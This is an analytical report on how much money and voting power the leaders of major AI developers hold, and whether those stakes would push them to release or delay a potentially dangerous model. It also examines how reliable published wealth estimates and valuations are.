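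Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year, with no bonus and no new stock. Meta still reported $25.1 million of pay for him in 2025, about as much as he gains when its share price rises by seven cents. Of this pay, $8.5 million was for security at his homes and on personal trips, $14 million was an allowance for further security for him and his family, and most of the rest was for private flights.

The next table uses a share price of $605.08 from trading on 5 November, as given in an automated market report, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Down 4% on Insider Selling* (Ryder, 2026). The share counts are from April and include stock units that were about to vest.

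| Person | Role | Shares | Value | Effect of a 1% move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive and chair | 341.8 million | $206.8 billion | $2.07 billion |
| Christopher Cox | Chief product officer | 319,428 | $193 million | $1.9 million |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer | 85,558 | $52 million | $520,000 |
| Susan Li | Chief financial officer | 31,429 | $19 million | $190,000 |
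| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |

Zuckerberg has pledged 12 million of his Meta shares, worth $7.3 billion on 5 November, as collateral for loans. These are only 3.5% of his stake, so a fall in the share price is unlikely to force him to sell much.

### One model, or the whole AI budget

If investors cut Anthropic's value by 5% because of a delayed model, Dario Amodei's stake would lose 5% of its value, or about $1.4 billion. Zuckerberg would lose a much smaller fraction of his stake from a delay at Meta. Suppose, for illustration, that new AI products account for a tenth of Meta's value, and that a three-month delay makes those products worth 5% less. Meta's shares would then fall by 0.5%, and he would lose about $1 billion. His loss in dollars isn't far below Amodei's, but only because he started with about seven times as much.

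The advertising business also gives Zuckerberg more to lose from a disaster. If a dangerous release halved the value of the whole company, he would lose $103 billion, about 100 times what the delay would cost him. An owner who cared only about his average financial result would release the model if the chance of disaster was below 1%, compared with 10% in the similar example for OpenAI. But if the disaster halved the value of the AI products and did not affect the advertising business, the threshold would be 10% here too.

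In practice, Meta's AI and advertising businesses overlap. In late 2025, advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $60 billion a year through Meta's fully AI-powered tools, according to PPC Land. Meta's total revenue that year was $201 billion. But Meta can keep improving the systems that choose and place ads while it holds back a new general-purpose model, so a safety delay should leave most of this income untouched.

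Decisions about the overall AI budget have changed his wealth far more. On 29 October 2025, Meta reported strong quarterly results but warned that its expenses would grow much faster in 2026, mainly because of AI infrastructure and pay for AI experts. The shares fell at once, according to Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal against the ten-vote stock, puts the loss in Meta's value at $214 billion. Zuckerberg lost about $29 billion of that, roughly the total wealth of each Anthropic co-founder in early December 2026.

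Zuckerberg didn't cut the budget. Meta spent $72 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and by October 2026 it expected to spend $135 billion to $140 billion for the year. dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) reported that investors reacted badly to the October plans too. Between 16 October and 5 November, the share price fell from $709 to $605, which cost Zuckerberg about $36 billion on paper, although other AI stocks were also falling.

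So Zuckerberg has repeatedly accepted large paper losses to build AI faster. He may expect the spending to make him richer eventually, or he may want Meta to lead in AI whatever it costs him. Either way, the fear of losing $1 billion probably wouldn't stop him from delaying a dangerous model. If he released one too early, ambition or fear of falling behind rivals would be a likelier reason than the immediate effect on the share price.

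### The wealth tax and the non-voting stock

In late 2025 a union proposed a tax on California's billionaires, which went to the state's voters in November 2026 as Proposition 40. It would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% of net worth on anyone worth at least $1 billion who lived in California on 1 January 2026. Zuckerberg's bill could have reached $12 billion, according to *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026). To pay it, he would have had to borrow or sell stock, and selling would have reduced his voting power at Meta.

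Meta was looking for a way to raise money for AI without reducing Zuckerberg's control. In May, management gave the board forecasts showing that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Zuckerberg told a committee of three directors that he wouldn't support a large sale of stock that reduced his voting power, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). The committee met 33 times in eight months.

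The talks became tense. In August, Zuckerberg asked for 20 new non-voting shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, which the committee called "excessive". It offered to issue the new stock only if the tax passed, and only enough to cover his tax bill. On 6 September he told the directors that he would have to start arranging a move by mid-September to live outside California by mid-October. Three days later, at a board dinner, he said he would put his Palo Alto home up for sale on 13 September. He and the committee agreed on terms on 14 September, and Meta announced the new stock on 21 October.

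Meta's directors wanted Zuckerberg to stay and considered it "crucial" that he remain close to the company's management and to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI division. This is good evidence that he is personally involved in the AI work, although under Meta's safety framework the Chief AI Officer has the power to approve a model.

Under the agreement, every shareholder will receive one Class C share, which has no vote, for each share they hold on 19 January 2027. This works like a two-for-one split, so it doesn't make anyone richer by itself. Zuckerberg may sell 20% of his new shares immediately, which is 10% of his whole economic stake. Meta calls the rest "stapled" because he can sell them only if he gives up an equal number of his ten-vote shares (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). But the restriction lifts on a further 2.5% each quarter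 while he runs the company (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*). In return, he has to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years while he leads it.

If he sold a tenth of his stake under the old rules, his share of the votes would drop from 60.8% to about 57.9%. With the new stock he can sell the same amount and keep all of his votes. (Dina cites a warning in Meta's filing that paying the tax could have cut his votes to about 53%. He would have to sell about a quarter of his stock to get that low, so the figure presumably allows for other changes as well.)

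At 2.5% a quarter, the remaining 80% would take eight years to sell. If the 2.5% refers to all of his new stock, Zuckerberg could sell every Class C share by early 2035. He would then own about 6.7% of Meta, before any dilution, and still have around 60% of the votes. At the 5 November price, he could sell about $103 billion of stock this way without weakening his control.

Selling shares would reduce Zuckerberg's financial reason to rush a model, but it would also reduce what he could lose if the model did harm. Class C stock's effect on Meta's budget seems more important. When new stock carried votes, he had a reason to limit how much Meta raised for AI, because he wanted to keep control. The limit wasn't urgent, since Meta could have raised about $700 billion before he lost his majority, according to Gerut. Class C stock removes it, because Meta can now sell stock to pay for data centres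 without reducing his share of the vote.

Two pension funds and two individual investors sued on 27 October to block the plan. They claim that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee and that its members weren't independent of him, according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). One member, Tony Xu, had disclosed a friendship with him. The investors also say his threat to leave California was empty, because the tax applied to people who had lived there on 1 January and moving would no longer let him avoid it. That is a fair point about this tax, but he had also told the committee that he didn't want to repeat the negotiation whenever someone proposed another tax.

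California's voters rejected the tax by 52.9% to 47.1% (Newsweek, *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide*, 2026). The union plans to try again in 2028 (CalMatters, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). The final agreement didn't depend on the vote, so Zuckerberg has the right to sell even though he doesn't owe the tax.

### The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

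Zuckerberg also wanted to be able to sell stock to meet his promises to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan. It now mainly funds biomedical research. In 2015 the couple promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, a larger fraction than the 80% that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged. The initiative is a company they control, so moving stock into it doesn't necessarily reduce his votes. For example, CZI Holdings, which is owned by a trust with Zuckerberg as sole trustee, holds nearly a third of the shares that Meta lists as his.

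### Alexandr Wang and the other executives

Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, has the clearest formal authority over a release, but his stake in the company is not public. US rules require a company to list the holdings of its directors and a few of its highest-ranking executives, and Wang doesn't appear in the proxy statement's tables of pay and ownership. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much he would gain or lose from a 1% move in the share price.

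Wang was already rich when he joined Meta. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and hired Wang, its co-founder and chief executive. Most of the money went to Scale's existing shareholders. Press estimates at the time put Wang's stake at around 15%, which would have meant a payment of roughly $2 billion. That cash doesn't depend on how well Meta's models do. The value of any Scale stock he kept may depend on them a little, if Meta buys more data from Scale when it trains more models.

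Wang presumably received Meta stock as well. Leading AI researchers have obtained pay deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Meta has been among the biggest spenders, according to Fortune (2026).

Much more is known about the stock options Meta gave other top executives in March 2026, its first for them since it went public in 2012. Zuckerberg received none. The recipients include Bosworth, Cox, Li, the chief legal officer Curtis Mahoney and the president Dina Powell McCormick, who helps lead the company's computing projects. Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying other senior leaders responsible for the company's biggest bets would get them too. That description would fit Wang, but Meta hasn't said whether he is included.

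The first group of options pays out only if Meta's shares reach $1,116.08, 84% above their price on 5 November. The last group requires a share price of $3,727.12, which would value Meta at more than $9 trillion, and all of the options expire in March 2031 (The Next Web, 2026). At the top price, the options would be worth $626 million, or between $787 million and $921 million with the stock units that some executives also received, according to Fortune (2026). These amounts are probably per person, because the difference between $626 million and $787 million is $161 million, the same figure The Next Web gave for Li's package.

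Unlike Musk at Tesla, Meta's executives have no operating goals to meet, but they have only half as long to reach their targets. *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) described this design as "comparatively more aggressive". The options pay out only if Meta's value roughly doubles, so an executive who keeps the advertising business growing steadily could easily see them expire worthless. A great success in AI is the most obvious way to reach that value by 2031.

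Like Musk's awards, the options are too far from paying out to have much effect on a decision about one model. For now, the ordinary stock that executives receive each year probably influences them more. Bosworth's restricted stock units that vested in 2025 were worth $67 million, and he had another $71 million unvested at the end of the year.

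## What do the salaried AI leaders at Google and Microsoft stand to gain?

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, had Alphabet stock worth about $913 million in March 2026. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, directly owned about $244 million of Microsoft stock in September. Neither company publishes the pay or stockholdings of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, or Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI.

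These four are employees whom someone else can dismiss, and they have far less money at stake than most of the founders in earlier sections. This makes them only somewhat freer than those founders to hold back a dangerous model.

### Why the filings leave out Hassabis and Suleyman

The US disclosure rules that let Meta leave out Alexandr Wang also apply to Google and Microsoft. Besides directors, they cover only the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers. An executive officer is roughly someone who runs a principal part of the business or makes policy for the whole company, and the company decides who qualifies.

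Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the combined holdings of the company's 14 directors and executive officers. The same table names 14 people, and Hassabis isn't one of them, so Alphabet doesn't count him as an executive officer. He therefore doesn't have to publicly report buying or selling Alphabet shares. One could argue that he should count, since DeepMind builds the Gemini models that Google uses across its products. Microsoft doesn't appear to publish Suleyman's pay.

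The AI leaders could earn more than the executives on the list and still not appear on it. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, received $42.2 million in 2025, the most of Alphabet's five named executives that year. Hassabis could have earned twice that without being listed. In 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making companies publish the pay of up to three employees who earned more than their top executives. Media companies objected that the rule would reveal what they paid their stars, and the commission never adopted it.

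Alphabet requires senior vice presidents to own at least $7.5 million of its stock, but it exempts the chief executives of its "Other Bets", the smaller companies it owns alongside Google. Hassabis also runs one of these, so outsiders can't assume he owns even that much.

### What Hassabis and Suleyman made from their start-ups

Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. Press reports put the price at about £400 million, or roughly $650 million. The founders had already sold part of the company to investors, and they haven't said how much each received. If Hassabis still owned between 10% and 30% of the company, he got £40 million to £120 million before tax.

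Any Google stock he has received since then could easily be worth more. Adjusted for splits, the share price has risen about tenfold since the sale, so a grant worth £10 million in early 2014 would have grown to around £100 million if he had kept it.

Hassabis is also the founder and chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet subsidiary that uses AI to design drugs. It raised $600 million in 2025, partly from investors outside Alphabet. There is no published figure for any stake he has in it. A stake wouldn't be surprising, because Alphabet has given Pichai an interest in two of its other subsidiaries. It would give Hassabis a reason to want better AI for biology, though a three-month delay to a general-purpose model would probably have little effect on the stake's value.

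Suleyman's share of the DeepMind sale is also unknown. He left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. The effect was close to that of a takeover, but Inflection continued to exist and its investors received much of the money. Presumably Suleyman had a large stake in Inflection and received Microsoft stock when he joined, but neither amount is public.

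Reid Hoffman, another Inflection co-founder, was on Microsoft's board at the time of the deal. He is due to leave the board at the annual meeting on 8 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*).

### Pichai's pay and stock

Alphabet reported $10.9 million of pay for Pichai in 2025, including $8.8 million for his security. But stock worth $336 million vested for him that year, and another 1.35 million shares, worth about $450 million, vested in February 2026. The reported figure is low because Alphabet grants him stock every three years and counts all of it in the year of the grant. It reported $226 million for 2022, the year of the previous grant. His salary has been $2 million since 2020 and he can't earn an annual bonus, according to Boardroom Alpha (2026), which reproduces a company filing.

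The stock table in the proxy statement is also misleading because it lists 227,560 shares for Pichai but leaves out Alphabet's Class C stock, which has no votes. PortfolioSavvy's *Sundar Pichai* (2026), a copy of his trading report from 4 March, shows 1.67 million Class C shares in his own name and 1.11 million in two family trusts. Including the shares in the proxy statement, the total is about 3.01 million, more than 13 times the number listed there. The $913 million figure uses the price of around $303 at which he sold some of his shares that day.

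Alphabet gave him a new award in March 2026.

| Part of the award | Target value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet stock units | $84 million | Staying in the job |
| Alphabet performance units | $126 million, in two equal parts | Alphabet's return to shareholders, ranked against the companies in the S&P 100 |
| Waymo units | about $130 million | The value of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis |
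| Wing units | about $45 million | The value of Wing, which delivers goods by drone |

About 45% of the target value therefore depends on taxis and drones, and a late Gemini model would hardly affect it.

The performance units are more sensitive. Alphabet starts to pay them out once its return passes the 25th percentile, pays the target at the 55th and pays the maximum at the 75th. If the maximum is twice the target, as it was for his 2022 award, each percentile point between the 55th and the 75th is worth about $6.3 million. With around 100 companies in the index, that is roughly what Pichai gains each time Alphabet overtakes one of them. (Last time he got the maximum easily, since Alphabet returned 204% over three years and finished at about the 93rd percentile.)

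If Google alone holds back a model, Alphabet may fall behind Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the ranking, since they are in the same index, but if all of them have to wait, its rank may barely change. These units therefore give Pichai a reason to prefer rules that bind the whole industry over holding back a model alone.

Shareholder return is the only financial measure in Alphabet's executive pay programme. Alphabet's directors concluded that the programme doesn't create risks likely to do serious harm to the company, but that conclusion doesn't cover whether it encourages risks to the public. Alphabet also bans its executives from hedging their stock or using it as collateral, so Pichai can't protect himself from a fall in the price the way some founders could.

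### Nadella's pay and stock

Microsoft awarded Nadella $90.6 million for the year to June 2026, about 6% less than the year before, Constantin reported, citing The Information. The drop was partly due to a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue, which reduced his cash bonus. In the previous year, he received about $84 million in stock, $9.5 million in cash incentives and a $2.5 million salary, according to Windows Central (2025). Some of the stock depends on how Microsoft performs over several years.

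On 1 September 2026 he sold 86,525 shares for $43.4 million, an average of $501.46 each, and directly owned 486,763 afterwards. These figures come from Williams (2026), in *Insider Selling*, a market report that looks automated, so they deserve some caution. They also exclude unvested awards and any stock he holds through trusts. Microsoft had 7.43 billion shares outstanding in July (*Form 10-K*, 2026), so he directly held about 0.007% of the company.

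In 2024, after serious security failures at Microsoft put other people at risk, Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus, and he received about $5 million instead of more than $10 million. His total pay that year was still $79 million, so the penalty was mild. But it shows that a board can tie a chief executive's pay to something other than growth, which could include AI safety.

### How the stakes compare

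Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control the company. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, mostly through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Their combined 52.7% lets them elect the whole board if they agree. Neither has a majority alone, unlike Elon Musk at SpaceX or Mark Zuckerberg at Meta.

Their economic interest is harder to determine because of the missing Class C stock. Page's voting shares alone make up about 3.2% of Alphabet's stock and Brin's about 3.0%, based on the total share counts in Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). In 2014, Google gave every shareholder one Class C share for each share they owned, so both men probably have hundreds of millions more shares.

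The table shows how much each leader's paper wealth changes when the company's share price or valuation moves by 10%. It leaves out unvested awards, and all dates are in 2026.

| Leader | Economic interest | Votes | Effect of a 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (SpaceX) | $669 billion, 7 December | 82.4% | $67 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | $207 billion, 5 November | About 61% | $20.7 billion |
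| Larry Page (Alphabet) | At least $118 billion, 4 March | 27.4% | At least $11.8 billion |
| Sergey Brin (Alphabet) | At least $109 billion, 4 March | 25.3% | At least $10.9 billion |
| Greg Brockman (OpenAI) | Nearly $30 billion, May | Unknown | About $3 billion |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | $28.7 billion, 3 December | Shares control of 50.1% with six co-founders | $2.9 billion |
| Sundar Pichai (Alphabet) | $913 million, 4 March | Under 0.01% | $91 million |
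| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | $244 million, 1 September | About 0.007% | $24 million |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | No direct stake, and a small indirect one of unknown size | None known | Unknown, probably small |
| Demis Hassabis (Alphabet) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Are salaried leaders freer to be cautious?

Pichai and Nadella would lose far less in dollars than Zuckerberg if delaying a model lowered their company's share price. Suppose Google holds back a Gemini model for three months and Alphabet's shares fall by 0.5%, the figure used earlier for a delay at Meta. Pichai would lose about $4.6 million. The same percentage fall in Microsoft's shares would cost Nadella $1.2 million, or about five days' pay, while in Meta's shares it would cost Zuckerberg $1 billion.

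But all three would lose the same 0.5% of their stock. If people judge a loss by its share of their fortune, Pichai has no more freedom to delay a model than Zuckerberg. Both have more than Amodei, because Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from other things, while Amodei's stock could fall by 5% after a delay. On this view, whether the company depends on its next model matters more than whether its leader is a founder or an employee.

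A salaried leader also has less power to refuse a release. Nobody can outvote Musk, but Page and Brin could replace the board that employs Pichai. In the same example, Pichai would lose $4.6 million, while Page and Brin together would lose at least $1.1 billion. Brin has also taken a direct interest in the pace of the work. In February 2025 he told Gemini staff that 60 hours a week was the most productive amount, according to a memo that the New York Times obtained.

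Page and Brin could also use their votes to protect a cautious chief executive from other investors. When Google went public in 2004, they defended their extra votes as a way to resist pressure for quick profits. Nadella has no such protector and would have to persuade his board and many ordinary shareholders. Pichai's freedom depends on what Page and Brin think about AI risk, which can't be inferred from their votes.

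Dismissal wouldn't ruin these men financially. Under the terms of Alphabet's existing awards, an executive dismissed without cause keeps part of the performance stock, in proportion to the time worked. Even if Pichai lost the entire 2026 award, he would keep the $913 million. He would lose his position and his influence over what Google builds next, which may well matter more to him than the money. A leader who cares about safety might give way on one release to avoid being replaced by someone less careful.

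Pichai can overrule Hassabis. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for an independent legal structure, partly because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI, and that Google refused. If that is right, DeepMind's leaders wanted a safeguard but didn't have the votes to get it.

On the other hand, Hassabis has a Nobel Prize, and investors would very likely fund a new laboratory if he started one. His resignation over a dangerous model would embarrass Google far more than delaying the model would. Suleyman's career suggests that an executive who leaves can soon find another senior job, since he left Google and was running Microsoft's AI division about two years later. Hassabis and Suleyman may therefore be better able to refuse to release a dangerous model than their job titles suggest, if they are willing to leave.

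### Stakes in rival developers

Both companies also make money when their competitors do well. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. If it bought none of the new shares in the March 2026 funding round, its stake fell to about 23%, worth $197 billion at that round's valuation. That was about 5% of Microsoft's market value at the September share price.

OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's largest customers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to the end of September, about 11% of the total and more than Xbox did. A pause at OpenAI that reduced its need for computers would therefore lower both Microsoft's revenue and the value of its stake in OpenAI. The loss on the stake would be small for Nadella personally. If OpenAI's valuation fell by 5%, Microsoft's stake would lose about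 $10 billion, of which his share would be about $650,000.

Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seats. Later funding rounds will have diluted that stake unless Google bought more. At the 3 December share price, a stake of 10% to 14% would be worth roughly $215 billion to $300 billion. A 10% move in Anthropic's share price would then change Alphabet's value by more than the three-month Gemini delay in the example above would.

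Microsoft also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX owned xAI, the maker of Grok. If Google has kept those shares, it also owns a small part of xAI.

These stakes make it slightly cheaper for Google to delay a model alone. In the Gemini example, Alphabet would lose about $18 billion of market value. If customers switched to Claude and Anthropic's value rose by half that amount, a 14% stake would recover about $1.3 billion. Google would get no such compensation in an industry-wide pause, and neither would SpaceX from its contract to rent computers to Anthropic.

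They also weaken a check that competition might otherwise provide. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a rival's model normally has a commercial reason to publicise it. If Google's researchers found one in Claude, publishing it could reduce the value of their employer's investment in Anthropic by billions.

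## How reliable are the published figures for these holdings?

It is usually easier to find out how many shares a leader owns than what the shares are worth. A securities filing or sworn testimony can establish the number, but a public company's share price keeps changing, and the latest price for a private company may be months out of date. If nobody has disclosed the number of shares, Forbes and Bloomberg have to estimate that too for their lists of the world's richest people. In May 2026, their estimates for Anthropic's co-founders differed by a factor of two.

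### Filings, testimony and leaks

Securities filings are the best source, because investors can sue a company and its officers over false statements in them. Most mistakes happen when people misread the ownership tables in these filings. US tables count shares that a person can vote or sell, or could acquire within 60 days, which isn't quite the same as the shares they would profit from. For example, Anthropic's table includes shares that Dario Amodei has given away, and some press estimates of Elon Musk's stake in SpaceX include shares he hasn't earned. Alphabet's table leaves out non-voting stock, which is most of what Sundar Pichai owns.

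Sworn testimony is nearly as reliable, because lying would be a crime and opposing lawyers often have documents to check the answers against. But witnesses answer only what they are asked, usually in round numbers. Greg Brockman told the court on 4 May 2026 that his OpenAI stock was worth nearly $30 billion, but that figure is a value, not a number of shares. Before then, the public had no figure for his stake. Newsday (2026) noted that the disclosure would put him on Forbes' list of the richest people. Forbes had apparently missed one of the largest fortunes in AI, although its list had more than 3,400 names in March (Scripps News, 2026).

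Company statements are the next most reliable source. OpenAI would take a legal risk by misstating who owns it, but it chooses what to publish and when. For example, its figures for the OpenAI Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes date from before the March 2026 funding round.

Leaks are the least reliable source. They can show that people are discussing a stake, as with the reported 7% for Sam Altman, but the number may be one side's proposal or a misunderstanding.

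### How the rich lists work

Morin, a consultant who estimates how much potential donors could give to charity, has compared the methods of the Forbes 400 and the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. Forbes reporters interview the billionaires when they can, along with their employees, lawyers and sometimes rivals. They also search court records and securities filings. Bloomberg updates its index every day after the New York markets close, and lets the billionaires or their representatives respond to its calculations.

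Forbes and Bloomberg both value a typical private company by comparing it with similar listed ones. For example, if listed competitors are worth ten times their annual revenue, a private company with $2 billion of revenue might be worth $20 billion. Forbes then subtracts 10%, and Bloomberg usually 5%, because a private stake is hard to sell quickly. A half stake in that company would then be worth $9 billion according to Forbes and $9.5 billion according to Bloomberg. For companies with venture capital backing, Forbes also considers private trades in the shares and the values that large investors put on their own holdings.

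The lists treat debts and gifts differently:

| | Forbes | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | Subtracts known debts | Makes no assumptions about personal debt |
| Listed shares used as collateral for a loan | Counts them, less any known debt | Leaves them out |
| Tax | No general deduction that Morin mentions | Deducts it at the country's highest rate, unless there is evidence for a lower one |
| Private assets | Estimates them from interviews and documents | Leaves them out if it can't verify who owns them |

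Forbes excludes money that a person has already put into a charitable foundation or a donor-advised fund, but a donor who has only pledged stock still owns it. Neither list seems to have subtracted the 80% that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged, which is reasonable because they can revoke the pledge.

Bloomberg also rates its confidence in each profile from one to five stars. One star means that the fortune consists mostly of private assets and that the estimate depends on several assumptions. News stories about a billionaire's fortune rarely mention the stars, even though an $8 billion estimate with one star is much less certain than one with five.

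### Testing the estimates against Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus made it possible to check both lists. The next table compares their earlier estimates with the co-founders' actual holdings. These averaged about 241 million shares each, worth $14.2 billion at the May–June funding round's price of $58.90 a share.

| Estimate | Assumed share of Anthropic | Value per co-founder | Error |
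|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, late May 2026 | Under 1% | Almost $8 billion | About 44% too low |
| Forbes, late May 2026 | Just over 1.7% | $16.6 billion | 17% too high |
| Forbes, early June 2026 | Over 1.6% | $15.5 billion | 9% too high |

NDTV reported the Bloomberg estimate, and Shopifreaks' *Anthropic's seven cofounders each see net worth more than double to $16.6B* (2026) and Chaudhary's *Wealth of 7 Anthropic co-founders surges to $15.5 billion each* (2026) reported the Forbes ones. Forbes doesn't seem to have applied its usual 10% discount, since 1.7% of the $965 billion valuation is already about $16.4 billion.

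Both lists used the same public valuation but had the wrong figures for how much of the company each founder owned. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to Oninvest, and Bloomberg's rule against counting assets it can't verify may have lowered its estimate. After the prospectus came out, Bloomberg raised its estimates of the founders' stakes to about 1.4% and of their fortunes to over $13 billion each, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市造富，7位联合创始人跻身全球300大富豪* (2026).

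In January Forbes had estimated that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That implies a 2% stake at the $183 billion valuation then in use. This stake was probably too high as well, although new shares diluted the founders between January and September. Fortune also noted that the estimate did not reflect reports of talks at a $350 billion valuation. By June, the January figure was off by a factor of nearly four, mostly because the valuation had risen so quickly.

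Forbes did better with Musk. In March 2026, before SpaceX published its prospectus, Forbes estimated his fortune at $839 billion. The SpaceX shares and options listed for him in the prospectus would have been worth $536 billion at the February merger price of about $105 a share. That leaves roughly $300 billion for Tesla and everything else. His Tesla shares and options were worth about $265 billion in December, so the Forbes total looks plausible, though this is only a loose check because Tesla's share price was different in March.

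Musk's stake was also easier to estimate because it was so large. If Forbes had been wrong by one percentage point about his 42% of SpaceX, its estimate of his stake would have been off by about 2%. The same mistake about an Anthropic co-founder with 1.4% would have put the estimate off by about 70%.

For Alphabet's co-founders, the Forbes rich list is more informative than the company's ownership table, which counts only voting shares. Larry Page's voting shares were worth about $118 billion in March and Sergey Brin's about $109 billion, while Forbes put their fortunes at $257 billion and $237 billion. If each man has as many non-voting shares as voting ones, their Alphabet stock was worth about $236 billion and $218 billion, and the rest of their fortunes could easily be cash and other investments. Forbes ranked both men above Mark Zuckerberg, who would have seemed far richer than either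 if only voting stock were counted.

### The $2 trillion forecast

Investors had expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion when it went public, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). On 20 November, the day after trading began, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a market value of around $1.1 trillion. The two figures count different numbers of shares, so the 45% gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic fell that far short of the forecast.

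The lower figure counts shares outstanding, which are those that already exist, but the forecast makes sense only on a fully diluted count. Lichtenberg calculated the fully diluted total from Anthropic's charitable fund, whose 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company. That puts the total at about 16.9 billion shares, so 240 million shares are 1.4% of the company.

The number of shares outstanding is much smaller. An amended prospectus from 10 November put it at 13.09 billion after the offering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Anthropic then sold 302 million more shares than it had planned in that prospectus, including 147 million extra shares that its underwriters bought. It announced the final total on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). There are therefore about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, and 240 million shares are 1.8% of them.

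The fully diluted share count had also grown by November. At the offering price of $83, the fully diluted valuation was about $1.49 trillion, which implies 18 billion shares. Options and stock awards account for about 2.8 billion of the gap between 13.4 billion and 18 billion. Shares set aside for future awards and Amazon's convertible notes presumably account for most of the rest.

The table uses 13.4 billion and 18 billion shares throughout.

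| Share price | Value of shares outstanding | Fully diluted value | Amodei's stake after the offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83, offering price | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion | $19.7 billion |
| $85, 20 November | $1.14 trillion | $1.53 trillion | $20.2 billion |
| $111, implied by the forecast | $1.49 trillion | $2 trillion | $26.4 billion |
| $121.04, 3 December | $1.62 trillion | $2.18 trillion | $28.7 billion |

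Anthropic's valuation was about 24% below the forecast on 20 November and 9% above it by 3 December. Someone who looked only at the $1.62 trillion figure for shares outstanding would have thought the valuation was still well below the forecast.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced a price range of $70 to $78 a share but gave no valuation, and press reports again gave different ones. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) used the fully diluted share count. *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026) gave about $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (EconoTimes, 2026) multiplied $78 by the shares outstanding, and described the result as lower than the $1.2–1.3 trillion that investors had reportedly discussed. If those investors were counting fully diluted shares, the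 top of Anthropic's range was higher than they had expected.

Multiplying the number of shares by the share price is a safer way to value one person's stake than using a percentage, because the result doesn't depend on which total share count a newspaper uses.

### Why a funding round can overstate a founder's wealth

OpenAI is still private, so Brockman's $30 billion depends on the price that investors paid in March 2026. Investors in such rounds usually buy preferred stock, which has extra rights, while founders and employees mostly hold common stock. The usual valuation treats both as equally valuable.

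One of these rights is to be repaid first in a sale. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists the stock from Anthropic's May–June round as having it. Suppose all $65 billion from the round carried this right and someone then bought Anthropic for half of its $965 billion valuation. The new investors owned about 7%, so they would get $32.5 billion if every share were paid the same amount. With the right, they could take back their full $65 billion, which would leave everyone else with 7% less. OpenAI's March round was larger relative to the company, so if its investors have the same right, a half-price sale would leave the other owners with about 17% less.

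*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimates how much such terms matter for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It uses legal filings to work out what each class of share was worth. The reported valuations were 48% above fair value on average, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Almost half the companies were worth less than $1 billion after the correction.

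Gornall and Strebulaev found that common stock, the kind founders hold, was overvalued by 56% on average. At that average, a founder whose common stock was supposedly worth $10 billion would have had about $6.4 billion. Many recent investors had strong protections. In 30% of the companies, these investors ranked ahead of all others, in 24% they could veto a stock market listing at a low price, and in 15% they were guaranteed a return if the company went public.

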